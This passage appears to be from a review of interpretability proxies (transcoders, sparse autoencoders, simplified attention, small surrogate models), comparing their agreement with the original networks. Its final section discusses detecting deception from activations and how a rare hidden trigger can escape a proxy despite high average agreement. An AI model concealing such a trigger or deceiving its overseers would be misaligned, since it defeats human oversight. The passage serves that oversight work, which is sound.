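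They also derived a test of whether a reconstruction preserves enough of the model's predictive ability. The original model's loss can't exceed the loss with the autoencoder plus the average gap between the two losses, plus a small correction for features missing from a calibration sample. With unlimited data, the bound at layer 4 is 15.7 + 10.4 + 0.2 = 26.3 bits, which is useless because a uniform guess has a loss of only 17.0. At layer 30 the bound is 7.2. But a reconstruction can pass this test and still change many of the model's predictions. Layer 20 passes with a bound of 12.5, although its reconstruction changes the most likely token almost two thirds of the time.

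At the other extreme, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, report 98.7% agreement after replacing the MLPs in the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model with transcoders. They compared one token per prompt on 50 prompts for each of three tasks (storing, updating and using memories), so the figure corresponds to 148 matches out of 150. In the updating task, the model only had to choose between adding, updating, deleting and doing nothing.

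| Study | Parts replaced | Test inputs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | All MLPs | Varied text, restricted to tokens the model predicted correctly with under 80% confidence | 50% |
| Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal | The whole internal state at one layer | Web text | 0% to 67% |
| Mao and colleagues | All MLPs | One token per prompt in three memory tasks | 98.7% |

These percentages can't be ranked against each other. An autoencoder that replaces the whole internal state discards whatever it fails to reconstruct, while a transcoder leaves the contributions of attention in place. The percentages also depend on the choice of prompts. Suppose a replacement model agrees with the original network on 95% of easy tokens and 50% of the rest. If half of all tokens are easy, its overall agreement is 72.5%, but it falls to 50% if researchers leave out the easy tokens.

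Error terms could matter even more, because with them even terrible transcoders would score close to 100% on the agreement test. Mao and colleagues added error terms for their main analysis, but when they describe the agreement test, they don't say whether they used them there too.

Researchers also differ in whether they let errors build up. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes three ways to test replaced MLPs, all of which a perfect copy would do equally well on. The first replaces a single MLP. The second replaces them all but gives each one the input it would have had in the original model. The third replaces them all and lets each one's errors affect the next.

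In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) measured how much this build-up can reduce accuracy. Their transcoders reproduced about 90% of the variance in the MLP outputs of a 12-layer image classifier. Replacing the last five MLPs left its accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes at 80.4%, but replacing all 12 reduced it to 68.9%, so the two versions must have disagreed on at least 11.5% of images. When the researchers replaced all 12 MLPs only for the token that summarises the image, accuracy was 80.9%. Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal predictions, however, because new mistakes can offset corrected ones.

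Generated images have no single answer on which a surrogate and the original network could agree. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaces all 32 MLPs it targets in an image generator and reports that the resulting images look much like the originals but are not identical.

None of these models is simple in the way a small tree or a short formula is. The transcoders for Qwen-3 0.6B have 163,840 features in each of 28 layers, and each feature has 1,024 input weights and 1,024 output weights. That comes to about 9.4 billion weights, more than 15 times as many as in the original model. A person can read, at most, the few features that matter for a given prompt.

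### Are the new features necessary?

One can keep the 50 or so most active neurons in each MLP and set the rest to zero, instead of training new features. Ameisen and colleagues found that this worked worse than transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski reproduced that result for Gemma 3 4B, where the remaining neurons reconstructed the MLP's output worse than a constant would. They then trained one linear map per layer to correct the pruned output. With this correction, pruning kept the model's predicted probabilities closer to the original's than transcoders did, both in Gemma and in other models.

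The adjusted neurons still reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately than the transcoders did, so some of what transcoders reproduce must have little effect on the model's predictions. A method can reconstruct a network's internal outputs more accurately than another and still match its predictions less well.

Many transcoder features were also close copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output weights. In the later layers of several models, these accounted for over half of all feature activity. They were also far more likely than other features to reappear after training with a different random seed. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, 94% of the neuron-like features reappeared, compared with roughly 9% of the others. In a transcoder with a million features, about 91% and 1% did. Most features in these dictionaries therefore depend on the random seed, much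 as the structure of an extracted tree can depend on the samples.

Transcoders still have advantages. For about three quarters of the two-word phrases, a transcoder feature fired on the phrase itself. Transcoder features were also easier to interpret than neurons over their full range of activity, though the two were about equally easy to interpret when strongly active.

### Simplified transformers on unfamiliar inputs

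A replacement that works on familiar inputs may fail on new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024), using two-layer transformers trained on 200,000 strings of balanced brackets, such as ([]){}. The strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The models had to predict closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening partners, which requires finding the most recent bracket still open.

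Friedman and colleagues tested the models on three kinds of string: strings that opened and closed brackets in a pattern seen in training but used different bracket types, strings with new patterns, and strings with deeper nesting than those in training. The original models were perfect on familiar patterns, almost perfect on new ones and about 75% accurate on deeper strings.

The researchers then simplified the second attention layer. Attention compares a *query*, a list of numbers for the current position, with a *key* for each earlier position, and takes most information from the best matches. They tried three simplifications:

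- keeping only the few directions along which queries and keys vary most in the training data
- replacing each query and key with the nearest of a fixed set of typical ones
- taking information only from the single best match

With only four directions, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. It often differed from the original on new patterns and deeper strings, even where the original was nearly always right. The typical queries and keys had the same weakness. This is probably because directions that hardly vary in the training strings become important in unfamiliar ones. Anyone who relied on these simplified models would have underestimated how well the original handles unfamiliar strings.

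By contrast, the model that kept only the best match was faithful to the original on familiar and new patterns. But it was slightly more accurate than the original on deeper strings, so it would have led people to overestimate the original's accuracy there.

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with larger models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java functions with brackets nested up to three deep, then tested them on more deeply nested Java and on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified models were again less faithful on unfamiliar code. The drop in faithfulness was larger for some kinds of prediction than others, and they suggest it is largest where the model has to apply a precise rule instead of combining many local clues.

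The bracket models were tiny, with an internal state of 32 numbers per token, so the size of the gaps may not carry over to large language models. Ameisen and colleagues later tried to reduce the problem by training on varied text and by matching every MLP instead of only the final output. They acknowledge that even a transcoder with no error on its training data could compute something different on unusual inputs. In one of their examples, a user asks for malware in scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refuses. Almost every node in the graph for the scrambled words is an error term, so the features can't explain how the model recognised the request.

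### Small language models as stand-ins

Another approach is to study a smaller network in place of a large one. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this to save money in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*. Explaining 50 GPT-4o answers with LIME, at 1,000 queries each, would have cost over $100. They instead fitted LIME's linear surrogate to a small open model and used it to explain the large one, which cut the cost by about 88%.

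The reported fidelity of over 90% is the rate at which the small model's surrogate predicts the large model's output on altered inputs, divided by the rate for a surrogate fitted to the large model. If these rates are 73% and 80%, the reported fidelity is 91%. The ratio can be high even when both surrogates explain the large model poorly. Suppose the large model gives the same answer on 85% of altered inputs and its own surrogate predicts 90% of its answers. A surrogate that always gives that answer would then score 85/90, or 94%.

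The figure also covers only inputs on which both models give the same answer. For the others, Liu and colleagues get the explanation from the large model. Before using a small model for a task, they test it on up to 50 examples and accept it only if they are 99% confident that the ratio is at least 0.9. About 99% of these acceptances were correct.

The explanations helped Liu and colleagues delete unimportant examples from GPT-4o's prompts while keeping at least 90% of its performance. On average, they could delete 55% of the examples with the small model's explanations, 60% with GPT-4o's own and 46% at random. The small model's explanations allowed 92% as much deletion as GPT-4o's own, but deleting at random allowed 76% as much. Liu and colleagues expect small models to be less reliable stand-ins for complex reasoning. Chlenski and colleagues found in sentence-deletion tests that the match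 varied greatly between questions.

### Can safety work rely on such proxies?

The best argument for using internal features is that they can reveal problems that behavioural tests miss. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers detected hidden deceptive behaviour from a model's activations. Researchers can also use a proxy to decide what to look for, then check for it in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues switched off features and compared the effects on other features with those their graphs predicted, finding a rank correlation of 0.72.

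Even an imperfect surrogate can help diagnose failures. Mao and colleagues used transcoder features to determine which stage of an AI agent's memory had failed. Their method was right 76.2% of the time, compared with 73.1% for a language model that read the agent's records and 67.4% for a trained probe.

The main argument against relying on proxies is that a proxy can give the same outputs as the original by different means, which Barez and colleagues call the *proxy fidelity problem*. For example, programs that compute $2(x + 1)$ and $2x + 2$ always agree, but only the first computes $x + 1$ along the way. Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible case in a language model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders confined to single layers show features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer version collapses this chain and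 hides the interaction, which may exist in the original model.

Small changes to the internal state expose such differences. One layer after a change, its effects in the local replacement model and the original model pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Many layers later, the match was much worse.

These differences matter most when researchers find nothing suspicious in the proxy. If the proxy contains a feature that seems to promote deception, they can switch that feature off in the original network and see what happens. But if the proxy contains no such feature, the original may still have one, as Barez and colleagues point out. High average agreement between the two offers little reassurance, because if a hidden trigger appears in one prompt out of 10,000, a proxy could miss every case and still agree with the original 99.99% of the time.

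Barez and colleagues suggest *interchange interventions* as a stricter test. Researchers run the original network on two inputs, copy part of the internal state from one run into the other, and record the new output. They then make the corresponding swap in the proxy and check whether its output changes in the same way. A proxy that takes different internal steps from the original is more likely to fail this test than a comparison of ordinary outputs, but the test only covers the inputs and swaps that researchers try.
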